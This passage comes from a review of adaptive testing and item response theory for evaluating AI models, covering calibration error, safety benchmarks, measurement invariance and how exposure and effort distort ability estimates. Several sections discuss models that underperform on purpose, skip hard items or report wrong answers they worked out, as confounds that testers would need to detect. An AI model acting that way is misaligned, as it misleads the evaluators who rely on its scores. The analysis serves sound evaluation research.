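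Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect on safety benchmarks. They split their models into two halves, calibrated the items separately on each, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination supplies about 8% of the information the software calculates when the item's difficulty matches the system's ability. Priors that pull extreme values towards the average raised these shares of discrimination to 68% and 76%. ATLAS has far more models to calibrate on, so its discriminations should shrink less, but its selection rule also favours items whose discrimination is overestimated.

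The cancellation argument assumes the item parameters are known, so it doesn't help when the likelihood uses wrong values for them.

### Tests calibrated on people, and scores that are not right or wrong

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a secure bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese medical examination, calibrated on more than 40,000 students. They first simulated 3,600 test-takers with known true ability. After 50 items, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.40 with adaptive selection and 0.51 with random selection. To reach a standard error of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 items on average and the random one 89. This difference is useful but much smaller than the reduction of about 98% that either method achieves relative to the full bank. Most of that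 reduction comes from accepting a less precise estimate.

They then tested 38 language models on the whole bank and again with adaptive tests, which averaged 37 items. The adaptive estimates correlated at 0.988 with the full-bank estimates. Their typical error was 0.150, compared with 0.174 for random tests of the same length. Random selection also tended to underestimate the strongest models, because it gave them too few hard questions.

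Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, a rank correlation of 1.0. This is hard to believe, because many pairs of models have nearly equal scores. On the full bank, for example, OpenAI's o1 is only 0.01 ahead of the model listed as gemini-pro. With standard errors near 0.3, a short test would order such a pair correctly barely more than half the time.

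At least one row of their results is also odd. The model qwen2.5-3b-instruct got 62.5% of its 24 adaptive items right, yet its ability estimate was −0.24. For that estimate to fit the two-parameter model, those items would have to average about −0.6 in difficulty or lower. But the bank's difficulties center on zero with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the selection rule should have tended to select items closer to the model's ability. The simulations don't depend on this table and are the better evidence that the method works.

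All these tests mark answers right or wrong, which doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarization. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected score μ follows the same logistic curve as before, with discrimination fixed at 1. The observed score has a variance of kμ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise in the scoring method. Scores vary most when the expected score is one half, so the software still selects items whose difficulty matches the system's ability.

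Since they care about rankings, they stop testing two neighbouring models once the order is clear. The estimated probability that model i is better than model j is

Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two models with standard errors of 0.3 must be about 0.83 apart before a 95% two-sided test separates them. The formula contains nothing about which items the two models answered, so it relies completely on the items sharing one scale.

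Balkır and colleagues tried this on 21 models and nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each round they calibrated on 17 models and ranked the other four, using about 20 items per model. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The average τ was 0.75 for the adaptive method (about 88% of pairs in the right order), 0.62 for random items (about 81%) and 0.71 for a fixed set of the most discriminating items (about 86%).

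The adaptive method's lead over the fixed set is small, and each did better in four of the nine pairings. The adaptive method's main advantage is that it shows when a ranking is unreliable. When it ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time. But it was cautious, calling 51% of pairs ties, while the full data left only 26% unresolved. Balkır and colleagues state that they aim to recover the benchmark's ranking, not a model's underlying ability.

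### Where random items do as well

Safety benchmarks give more mixed results. On these benchmarks a "right" answer is usually a safe one, so θ stands for a tendency to respond safely. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They set aside ten models at a time, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared how the ten ranked on a few items with how they ranked by average safety score on the full benchmark. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits.

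The table gives the rank correlation at the test length where adaptive selection first reached 0.90. Adaptive selection never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row gives the correlation at the longest test length tried. The random column gives the higher of two correlations for randomly selected items, one using the average safety score and the other using the ability estimate.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
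|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six adaptively selected items from AIR-Bench ranked the models far better than six random ones, but the advantage had disappeared by about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so adaptive selection soon uses them up while larger random samples include more of them by chance. The second part of this explanation is doubtful, because a random sample of 50 has less than a 1% chance of including any given item. More likely, 50 items of almost any kind are enough to rank ten models that differ widely.

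When items were chosen at random, the scoring method made little difference on most of these benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, for example, the average safety score gave 0.73 and the ability estimate 0.74. Hofmann and colleagues found large gains in validity, but they had a different target. They predicted ranks on another benchmark, where giving less weight to poor items can help. Spagliardi and colleagues tried to recover the average score on the benchmark the items came from. Every item, including the poor ones, counts equally toward that average, so a random sample is well suited to estimating it.

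SafetyBench is the most troubling case. With 19 items, adaptive selection did better than random sampling, at roughly 0.71 against 0.46. But random sampling passed 0.90 at about 556 items, and adaptive selection still hadn't done so at 3,000. Scoring can't be the cause, since random items reached 0.97 when they too were scored with ability estimates, so the fault must lie in which items the software chose.

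One likely reason is poor calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues had results from only 29 models on SafetyBench and set ten aside, so they calibrated over 11,000 items on 19 models. Many of the discrimination estimates that guided selection must have been little better than noise. Another likely reason is narrow coverage. When they built fixed sets of 68 items by information, spreading the selection evenly over four bands of difficulty raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.84. SafetyBench also covers seven categories of safety. A random sample represents all of them in proportion, but the most informative items could come mainly from one or two.

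If a bank measures a single ability, narrow coverage only makes the score less precise, because every item bears on the same θ. If it measures several, the choice of items also changes what the score means. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that safety benchmarks measure more than one thing. They tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items, and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark. About ten adaptive items recovered the full score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. But a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

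Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01. If testers pooled items on both in one adaptive bank, an AI model's score would depend on the mix of items the software picked, and models given different mixes would in effect be scored on different scales. The selection factors would still cancel from the likelihood, but the likelihood would come from a statistical model with one ability, when the AI models have at least two.

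## The case that scores mix ability with prior exposure and effort

Even if an item bank measures a single ability and every item parameter is right, the ability estimate also assumes that only ability and chance determine whether a system answers correctly. A system may pass an item because the answer was in its training data, or fail one because it refused to answer or made little effort. Sceptics conclude that a score records what a system did on one occasion, and that ability is only one cause of what it did.

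### Capability and performance

This argument needs a definition of capability that doesn't reduce to scores. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin still has this ability if he misjudges vases because he is distracted or the light is poor. If he lacked the ability, he could still sort every vase correctly because he had seen those vases before and memorised their labels, or because he sorted them by condition and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

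Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output, so they can say a model "tried" without claiming that it has intentions. They suggest testing this by checking whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but its answer won't change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

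Under this proposal, an evaluator would discard every output that isn't an attempt and find the success rate among the rest, then repeat this under several background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling settings. The model would count as having the capability if it succeeded reliably under at least one set of conditions. When two models are compared, each should therefore get the prompts that suit it best, even if those prompts differ. The adaptive tests described so far mostly score every reply they can mark instead, and do so under one set of conditions.

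The test for attempts has gaps, some of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. In translation, for example, the test is hard to apply because almost any rewording of the input changes the task. It is also unclear how much a question must be reworded before a model can no longer answer it from memory. A system that works out the right answer but consistently reports a wrong one could also pass the test, and its answers would then count as genuine but failed attempts.

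A harder case for Harding and Sharadin's definition is a model trained so effectively that it never attempts a harmful task under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to call it capable. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, which they would judge by how probable the relevant outputs are. Under this requirement, a model does not have a capability that no prompt could bring out.

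A score that reflects prior exposure can still be valid. A model that has memorised the answers lacks the general capability, but Harding and Sharadin allow that it has a narrower one in a deployment where it is only ever asked those questions. Its score is misleading only if someone takes it as a measure of how the model would do on new questions.

### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would break if someone did. They define a capability as a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation, and a propensity as one that varies with incentives, such as whether the prompt suggests that someone is monitoring the system. Performance depends on both.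 An adaptive test varies the difficulty of its items but usually not the incentives, so it covers only part of the system's behaviour.

Voudouris and colleagues object to item response theory mainly because AI evaluators usually infer difficulty and ability from the same table of right and wrong answers. A high difficulty then means only that many systems failed the item. Two items with the same difficulty may require different skills, and the item parameters don't show why either is hard. Voudouris and colleagues want testers to define the demands of a task before the test. For arithmetic, these could be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Testers would then vary each demand and record how the success rate changes.

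Voudouris and colleagues object to how AI evaluators use item response models, not to the models themselves. They point out that in research on human working memory, theory predicts which items will be hard before anyone takes the test. Voudouris is also a senior author of the study of safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which relies on item response theory.

Defining the demands of test items in advance would give a score a clearer meaning, but it wouldn't separate ability from effort. A system that gives up on long problems shows the same drop in success rate as one that can't solve them. Testers would have to vary the incentives as well as the number of steps to distinguish the two.

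Testers also have to say whether they are measuring a language model or the deployed product built on it. The model may be able to produce harmful content that the product, with its filters, never shows. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. In that case, an estimate for the product is a poor guide to the model.

### A model with three causes

A simple formula shows how much exposure and effort could matter. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data from AI systems:

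P(right) = w[k + (1 − k)P]

Here P is the ordinary IRT probability, w is the chance that the system makes an earnest attempt, and k is the chance that it already knows the answer. A known answer is always right, and an item without an earnest attempt always counts as wrong. If w = 1 and k = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary model.

Both parts have counterparts in human testing. In *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, Chen, Lee and Li (2020) study how to detect exam items whose properties have changed, for example because they leaked. They track each item with a statistic whose distribution changes when the item's properties do. The part in square brackets makes a similar switch between known and unknown items, but adds the assumption that a known answer is always right.

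*Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* describes the closest counterpart to w, the effort-moderated model of Wise and DeMars. When people work on a multiple-choice item, their chance of success follows the ordinary three-parameter model. When they guess rapidly, it is one divided by the number of options, whatever their ability. The software classifies each answer as worked or guessed by comparing the response time with a threshold. In the illustration, by contrast, nobody observes which items the system attempted, and an unattempted item scores zero, as with a refusal or an empty reply.

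Some AI evaluations score missing attempts as wrong answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, gives wrong, empty and unreadable replies the same score of zero, so a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject is scored as if it didn't know the answer. The framework then estimates ability with a guessing parameter of 0.25. If every item's difficulty equals a model's ability, the model passes 62.5% of the items when it answers them all, but only 50% when it leaves a fifth of them empty, which makes its ability estimate 0.69 logits too low.

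In an adaptive Rasch test, the estimate rises while the system passes more than half of its items and falls while it passes fewer, so it settles at the difficulty where the system passes exactly half. In the ordinary model that difficulty equals the system's ability. In the illustration, the estimate settles away from the true ability by

error = ln[(2w − 1) / (1 − 2kw)]

provided that w is above 0.5 and kw is below 0.5. If the system makes a full effort but knows 30% of the answers in advance, the software has to raise the difficulty until the system solves only 2/7 of the items by ability. Together with the known answers, that gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. A system that solves 2/7 of its items is working 0.92 logits above its ability, so its estimate is 0.92 too high. If it knows no answers but attempts only 70% of the items, it must solve 5/7 of those it attempts, which puts the estimate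 0.92 too low.

| Share of items affected | Error if the system already knows those answers | Error if it makes no attempt at those items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| 20% | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| 30% | +0.92 | −0.92 |
| 40% | +1.61 | −1.61 |
| 50% or more | climbs to the top of the bank | sinks to the bottom of the bank |

In the last row, the system does not pass exactly half of the items at any difficulty. A system that knows half the answers passes more than half of the items at every difficulty, while one that attempts only half of them always passes fewer than half.

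The standard error does not reflect this because it covers only chance error. After 45 matched items, it is 0.30 regardless of k and w, while an error of 0.92 is about three times as large.

The error also depends on how the system skips items. If it guesses among four options on the 30% that it doesn't attempt, it gets a quarter of them right, and the error shrinks from −0.92 to −0.44. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* points out that guessing can even raise an estimate when people guess on items they would otherwise have failed. Under the Rasch model, if an item is more than 1.1 logits above a system's ability, a blind guess among four options is more likely to be correct than a real attempt. An adaptive test rarely picks such items once the estimate has settled near the true ability, so guessing during an adaptive test usually lowers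 the estimate.

If every system had the same k and w, all the estimates would shift together and their order wouldn't change. Comparisons are biased when k or w differs between systems, including between a new system and those used for calibration. If the calibration systems knew 30% of the answers, the items look about 0.92 logits easier than they are. A new system with no exposure that makes a full effort then scores about 0.92 logits too low relative to the calibration systems.

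### Why the answers alone cannot identify the cause

Suppose a developer updates a model, and its estimate falls from 1.92 to 1.00 between two adaptive tests that use different items. At least three explanations predict this result:

- The update lowered the model's ability from 1.92 to 1.00.
- Both versions have an ability of 1.00, but the old version already knew 30% of the answers on its test, while the new version knew none on its own.
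- Both versions have an ability of 1.92, but the new version made an earnest attempt at only 70% of its items.

In all three cases, the new version passes half of the items with a difficulty of 1.00. If every item had that difficulty, no analysis of the answers could distinguish the three explanations, because each predicts the same chance of success on every item. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More items of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would only make the estimate of 1.00 more precise.

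Real tests include some items that are easier or harder than the system's estimated ability, and results on these give a little evidence of whether exposure or effort affected the score. On items one logit harder than the estimate, a system that tries every item and has seen none of them before passes 27%. A system that attempts only 70% of its items passes 34%, and one that already knows 30% of the answers from prior exposure passes 39%. In the last two cases, the success rate changes more slowly with difficulty than the Rasch model predicts.

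Detecting even the larger gap, 39% against 27%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 110 items at that difficulty, and an adaptive test selects few such items. A flatter curve also has more ordinary explanations, such as calibration that overestimated how well the items discriminate.

Known answers are especially hard to tell from lucky guesses. With w = 1, the illustration has the same formula as the three-parameter model, with k in place of the guessing parameter c. A lower w adds a ceiling, so even the easiest items have a success rate of only w. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added floors and ceilings to the items on their eight safety benchmarks. After a penalty for the extra parameters (the Akaike criterion), a floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, and a floor and ceiling together on none. But each item's floor and ceiling were the same for every model, so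 the result doesn't rule out a floor or ceiling specific to one model.

The argument depends on k and w being roughly the same for every item. If a system knows only the items from one leaked set, or underperforms on only one subject, it will pass hard items while failing easier ones, a pattern testers can look for. The same study found that when a prompt changed a model's behaviour on every item, its answers mostly looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

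### What outside evidence adds

Defenders of ability estimates can accept all this and reply that testers don't have to rely on the answers alone. If testers can change one cause while holding the others fixed, the explanations predict different results. For the updated model, testers could retest the old version on items that no model has seen, and retest the new version with different prompts or stronger incentives. The table gives the expected estimates if the unseen items remove all exposure and the changed conditions restore full effort.

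| Cause of the fall from 1.92 to 1.00 | Old version on fresh items | New version under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Fewer known answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Less effort | 1.92 | 1.92 |

If a system's weights and test conditions haven't changed, its ability shouldn't have either, so an estimate lower than its earlier ones suggests another cause. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used past estimates to detect most of the uniform changes that the answer patterns had not revealed.

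Human testing also relies on evidence from outside the answers. Testers usually judge effort from response times. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* reports that an effort index based on response times agreed with people's own reports of their effort but was distinct from their SAT scores, as a measure of effort rather than ability should be. Testers would need to validate an equivalent for language models, whose response times depend on hardware and output length.

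Outside evidence of exposure often comes from older data. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) presents a model that attributes every departure from the expected pattern to leaked items, even though a second ability could produce the same departures. The paper's defence is that testers can check this assumption on historical results from a similar population, collected when no items had leaked. Chen and colleagues, who monitor items over time, use an item response model to adjust for the group's ability, because the percentage of people who pass an item can rise either when the item leaks or when a more able group takes the test.

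One way to score answers that weren't attempts is to treat them as missing. The effort-moderated model does this with rapid guesses, much as Harding and Sharadin discard outputs that aren't attempts. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* explains that this reduces bias compared with marking the guesses wrong, but makes the estimate less precise. With 30% of answers discarded, for example, a test needs about 64 matched items instead of 45 to reach a standard error of 0.3.

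The method also assumes that rapid guessing happens at random, which may well be false for an AI system that declines the questions it finds hardest. In the extreme case, a system declines exactly the items it would have failed, so every remaining answer is right and the estimate rises to the top of the item bank's range. Marking the declined items wrong would have given the correct estimate.

Correcting for only prior exposure or only low effort can make an ability estimate worse. A system that knows 30% of the answers from prior exposure and attempts 77% of the items gets almost exactly the right estimate, because the two errors cancel. Fresh items remove the effect of prior exposure but not of low effort, so the estimate comes out about 0.62 too low.

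Fresh items can settle the question of exposure if testers know how hard the items are and are sure that no system has seen them. Effort is harder to check, because no retest can confirm that a system tried its best. If the estimate rises under a new prompt or incentive, and the change gave away no answers, the earlier score was too low. If it doesn't rise, the system may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the conditions that would bring out its full effort. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may fit more than one explanation, and they suggest that researchers may then have to intervene on the model's internal representations to find out what it was doing.

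## Whether item parameters hold for a new AI system

Adaptive testing software interprets a new AI system's answers using item parameters that testers estimated from other systems. Chang and Ying's proof that ability estimates approach the true ability as a test gets longer takes those parameters as given. Defenders of adaptive scores treat difficulty as a property of the item that is the same for every system. Sceptics reply that a difficulty value only summarises how one group of models did, and that a system with different training may find different items hard.

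Item parameters can mislead because testers had too few models to estimate them well, or because good estimates for the old models don't apply to the new one. More calibration data fixes only the first problem. The second doesn't arise if the items have what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that systems of equal ability have the same chance of passing an item, whatever group they belong to.

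Some failures of invariance have little effect on the score. Suppose each item is harder or easier for the new system than its parameters imply, by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Over 45 matched Rasch items these errors mostly cancel, and the standard error grows only from 0.30 to 0.31. But if a third of the items are one logit easier for the new system, perhaps because developers have started to train on that kind of task, the estimate is about a third of a logit too high, and a longer test doesn't reduce this error.

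If every item is one logit easier for a new AI system than its calibrated difficulty implies, the system's ability estimate rises by one logit, and this cannot be distinguished from a gain in ability by analyzing the answers. On that item bank, it arguably is a gain in ability. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict performance on tasks outside the bank.

### Few models, many items

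Zheng and colleagues used a Chinese medical examination with 2,815 items, whose parameters were estimated from more than 40,000 students. AI evaluators usually have far fewer test-takers than items. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, fits item response models to 69 AI models on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond and to 55 models on the 350 items of JudgeBench. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive with over 160,000 items but only 444 models in total, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

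Adding items helps estimate the models' abilities, but it can't make up for having too few models, because each item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from the models' answers to that item. The table shows a calculated best case for an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. It assumes that testers already know every model's ability and that the abilities follow a standard normal distribution.

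| Calibration sample | Models | Standard error of discrimination | Standard error of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench (Spagliardi and colleagues) | 19 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond (*Every Eval Ever*) | 69 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Safety benchmarks (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | 192 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| ARC (Li and colleagues) | 3,747 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With 19 models, roughly one sound item in 20 would seem to have a negative discrimination.

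Real samples are less informative than the best case, because AI models' abilities are bunched together. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, testers need about seven times as many models to estimate discrimination equally well. Many models are also closely related. In one experiment on ARC, a set of science questions, Li and colleagues used 321 models from the Mixtral family alone. Related models tend to share quirks, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. If 100 models come from ten families of ten, and answers to an item within each family still correlate at 0.3 after accounting for ability, then by the usual formula for clustered samples they provide about as much information as 27 unrelated models.

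Land and Bikel left out near-duplicates by choosing 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. This makes the sample smaller, but its size better reflects how much independent evidence it contains.

### How the estimation method matters

With so few models, the choice of estimation method matters. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) compares the common methods. Joint maximum likelihood estimates the abilities and item parameters together. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the possible abilities, usually assuming they follow a bell curve, and estimates only the item parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many samples from the posterior distribution, so it also shows how uncertain each parameter is, but the computation grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns. Variational inference is faster because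 it approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution that is easy to fit.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well methods for estimating item response models work on AI data. They simulated answers under three common item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. Because they had simulated the data, they could check the estimates against the true parameters. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a "pseudo-Siamese" neural estimator, which uses parallel networks to process the language models and the items. They ran 18,000 conditions in all.

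No estimation method worked well in all conditions. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could handle large benchmarks, but they gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. This is a problem for a benchmark with thousands of items and a few dozen models, because its size makes testers more likely to use scalable estimators, which are unreliable with so few models.

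The unreliable rankings are the more damaging result for adaptive testing, because its defenders could otherwise concede that the scale is rough and still claim that it orders the models correctly. Jiang and colleagues also checked predictions of performance, but don't list them among the failures they single out. Predictions are easier to get right, because errors in an item's difficulty and discrimination can offset each other over the range of ability where the calibration models lie. Those errors may not offset each other for a new system outside that range.

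Li and colleagues had thousands of models, so their main difficulty was the number of items. They split each bank into parts, calibrated each part separately and then put the parts on one scale. Since every model had answered every item, they could do this by matching the average and spread of the models' abilities across parts. This matching is sound if every part measures the same ability. They split HellaSwag's 5,600 items into 50 parts, which by their formula cuts the computation about 2,500-fold.

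They also removed models below the 0.1st percentile to bring the distribution of abilities closer to normal. This prevents a few near-random models from destabilising the fit, but removing one model in a thousand can't make a bimodal distribution normal.

### Capitalization on chance

An adaptive test increases the effect of calibration errors because it tends to select items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Van der Linden and Glas described this problem, called capitalization on chance, for adaptive tests in 2000.

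In an extreme example, every item in a bank has a true discrimination of 1, and calibration adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, about what 69 models would give. The 5% of items with the highest estimated discriminations would then average 1.62, although their true discrimination is still 1. Software that used only those items would report a standard error of 0.30 when the correct figure is about 0.49.

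In the split-half test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half of the models lost most of that discrimination in the other half unless priors limited extreme values. The next table converts the remaining shares of discrimination into standard errors. These are calculated here, not reported in the study, and assume that the items' difficulties match the system's ability. The standard error is inversely proportional to the share that remains.

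| Benchmark and method | Discrimination kept | True standard error relative to the stated one | True value when the software states 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no priors | 28% | 3.6 times | 1.07 |
| HarmBench, no priors | 38% | 2.6 times | 0.79 |
| AdvBench, priors | 68% | 1.5 times | 0.44 |
| HarmBench, priors | 76% | 1.3 times | 0.39 |

At 1.07, the test can barely distinguish an average system from one that is a standard deviation better. These figures are for the 25 most extreme items, though, and a test that drew on a wider range of items would lose less precision.

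The fits without priors do so badly partly because some discriminations have no finite estimate. If all the stronger calibration models pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. Such a perfect split is much more likely with 20 models than with 20,000 students. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept, which depends on its difficulty. They found that the priors barely changed most of the parameters. They warn that samples of this size will be normal in AI testing for some time, so testers should not rely on their software's default settings.

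A tester could avoid the problem by using the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally and so has no separate discriminations to overestimate. But the data rejected that assumption on all eight of their benchmarks, and discriminations varied about tenfold within each one. With data from very few AI models, the Rasch model may still do better than a more realistic model whose parameters are badly estimated. Land and Bikel assumed equal discriminations only in a first step, within each of the 32 sets of items, to estimate the AI models' abilities. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted their four-parameter model to the items one by one, because fitting everything at once involves about 80,000 parameters and can settle on a wrong solution.

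Another remedy is to estimate item parameters separately from two halves of the models, then select items with one set of estimates and score the answers with the other. If chance inflated an item's discrimination estimate in the first set, that estimate is then not used to compute the score or its standard error.

Difficulty estimates have a similar problem at the ends of the scale, and a strong new system gets most of its items from the top end. If true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and calibration errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, items with an estimated difficulty of 2 have an average true difficulty of only 1.6. A system that passes half of them would get an ability estimate about 0.4 too high. A prior on difficulty corrects this on average if it describes the item bank well.

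### Model fit

An item response model should at least fit the AI systems used to estimate its item parameters before anyone asks whether those parameters hold for a new system. Li and colleagues checked this fit with the M2 statistic, which compares how often the systems passed each item and each pair of items with what the fitted model predicts. They converted M2 to RMSEA, a measure of misfit that allows for chance. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.05 is good, up to 0.08 is acceptable and above 0.10 is poor. They also checked the item response models behind two shorter fixed tests, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, for which no fit statistics had been reported.

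| Benchmark | ATLAS | metabench | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.057 | 0.052 | 364 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.069 | 0.139 | 371 |
| HellaSwag | 0.048 | 0.050 | 647 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.042 | 507 |
| ARC | 0.060 | 0.081 | 370 |

ATLAS fits acceptably or well throughout. Metabench fits slightly better than ATLAS on WinoGrande and GSM8K but poorly on TruthfulQA. The tinyBenchmarks figures are thousands of times the threshold for poor fit, which suggests that the calculation failed and that they don't measure how bad the fit is. Li and colleagues attribute these figures to a statistical model that estimates up to 15 abilities from only 395 language models. That is a good reason to distrust the tinyBenchmarks item parameters, even if its subset of items still predicts full-benchmark scores.

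Good fit shows that one curve per item describes the calibration models taken together. It is weaker evidence that the curves hold for a new system, which could depart from them without affecting the fit statistic because its responses weren't in the data.

### New families and later models

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on models from outside the calibration sample, using ARC. In one experiment they calibrated on 3,296 models and tested on the Mixtral family, whose "mixture of experts" design activates only part of the network for each input. In another they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested on 322 later ones, leaving out 844 models with no release date. The table gives the mean error in estimated ability at three target standard errors, with a random split for comparison.

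| Target standard error | Random split | Mixtral family held out | Later models held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

Holding out Mixtral barely changed the errors, but they were 31% to 50% larger for later models. Errors in reconstructed percentage correct rose from about 3 percentage points to 4–5 in both experiments. Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well.

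Their experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because "error" here is the gap between the short adaptive test's estimate and an estimate from the whole bank, and both use the old item parameters. If every item had become one logit easier for the later models, both estimates would have risen by about a logit and the gap would have stayed much the same. The reconstructed percentages would also miss the shift, because they are calculated from an ability estimate that would absorb it. The results do show that the short and long tests still mostly agree for later models, but that agreement was already declining for the first models after the cutoff. The calibration models are now more than two years old, and a system from 2026 presumably differs from them more than those 322 models did.

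Other stability checks cover newer models but are less demanding. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* leaves out one developer's models at a time from a pool of 122 models tested on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, and finds difficulty and discrimination "relatively stable". This is direct evidence on whether a model from a new developer would shift the scale, though the remaining models come from the same period as those left out and probably learned from much of the same text. Land and Bikel, whose models date from 2023 to 2026 and include leading commercial ones, found that their fit predicted held-out answers well, except on sets with many mislabelled items. Those answers came from models already in the sample, which makes them easier to predict than a new model's answers.

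*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used only 12 models. It re-estimated the item difficulties 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and the new values correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average for every benchmark. This is very weak evidence of stability, because each new estimate uses 11 of the same 12 models as the original. Even if every answer were a coin flip and no item were harder than another, the number of models passing each item would correlate at √(11/12), or about 0.96, with the number passing after one model was dropped. The split-half test is harder to pass because its two samples share no models.

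Fonseca Rivera and colleagues evaluated their short tests on models they had held out at random, not by developer or date. They say their results don't show that the same items will remain informative for future models.

Item difficulty can also depend on parts of the test unrelated to the model's own abilities. Benchmarks for AI agents test a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it recover from errors. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model's estimated ability then partly reflects the scaffold. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, has results for 134 such combinations. If a later scaffold handles file searches automatically, only the tasks that were hard mainly because of the searching become easier. Longer tests can't remove this kind of shared shift.

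When an AI model grades the answers, the judge can also break invariance. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate that when GPT-4 judges MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, it adds 0.41 to the log-odds of a win for a model from its own family. That raises an even chance of winning to 60%. They give no confidence interval for the estimate. Their corrected scores are also puzzling, because models from the judge's family rise when removing favouritism should lower them.

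### One ability or several

A new system can also fit the scale poorly because it is strong where earlier systems were weak. If a bank measures several abilities that were correlated across the calibration models, a single θ fits those models well, and testers have no reason to suspect that one θ is inadequate until they test a system that is strong in some of those abilities and weak in others.

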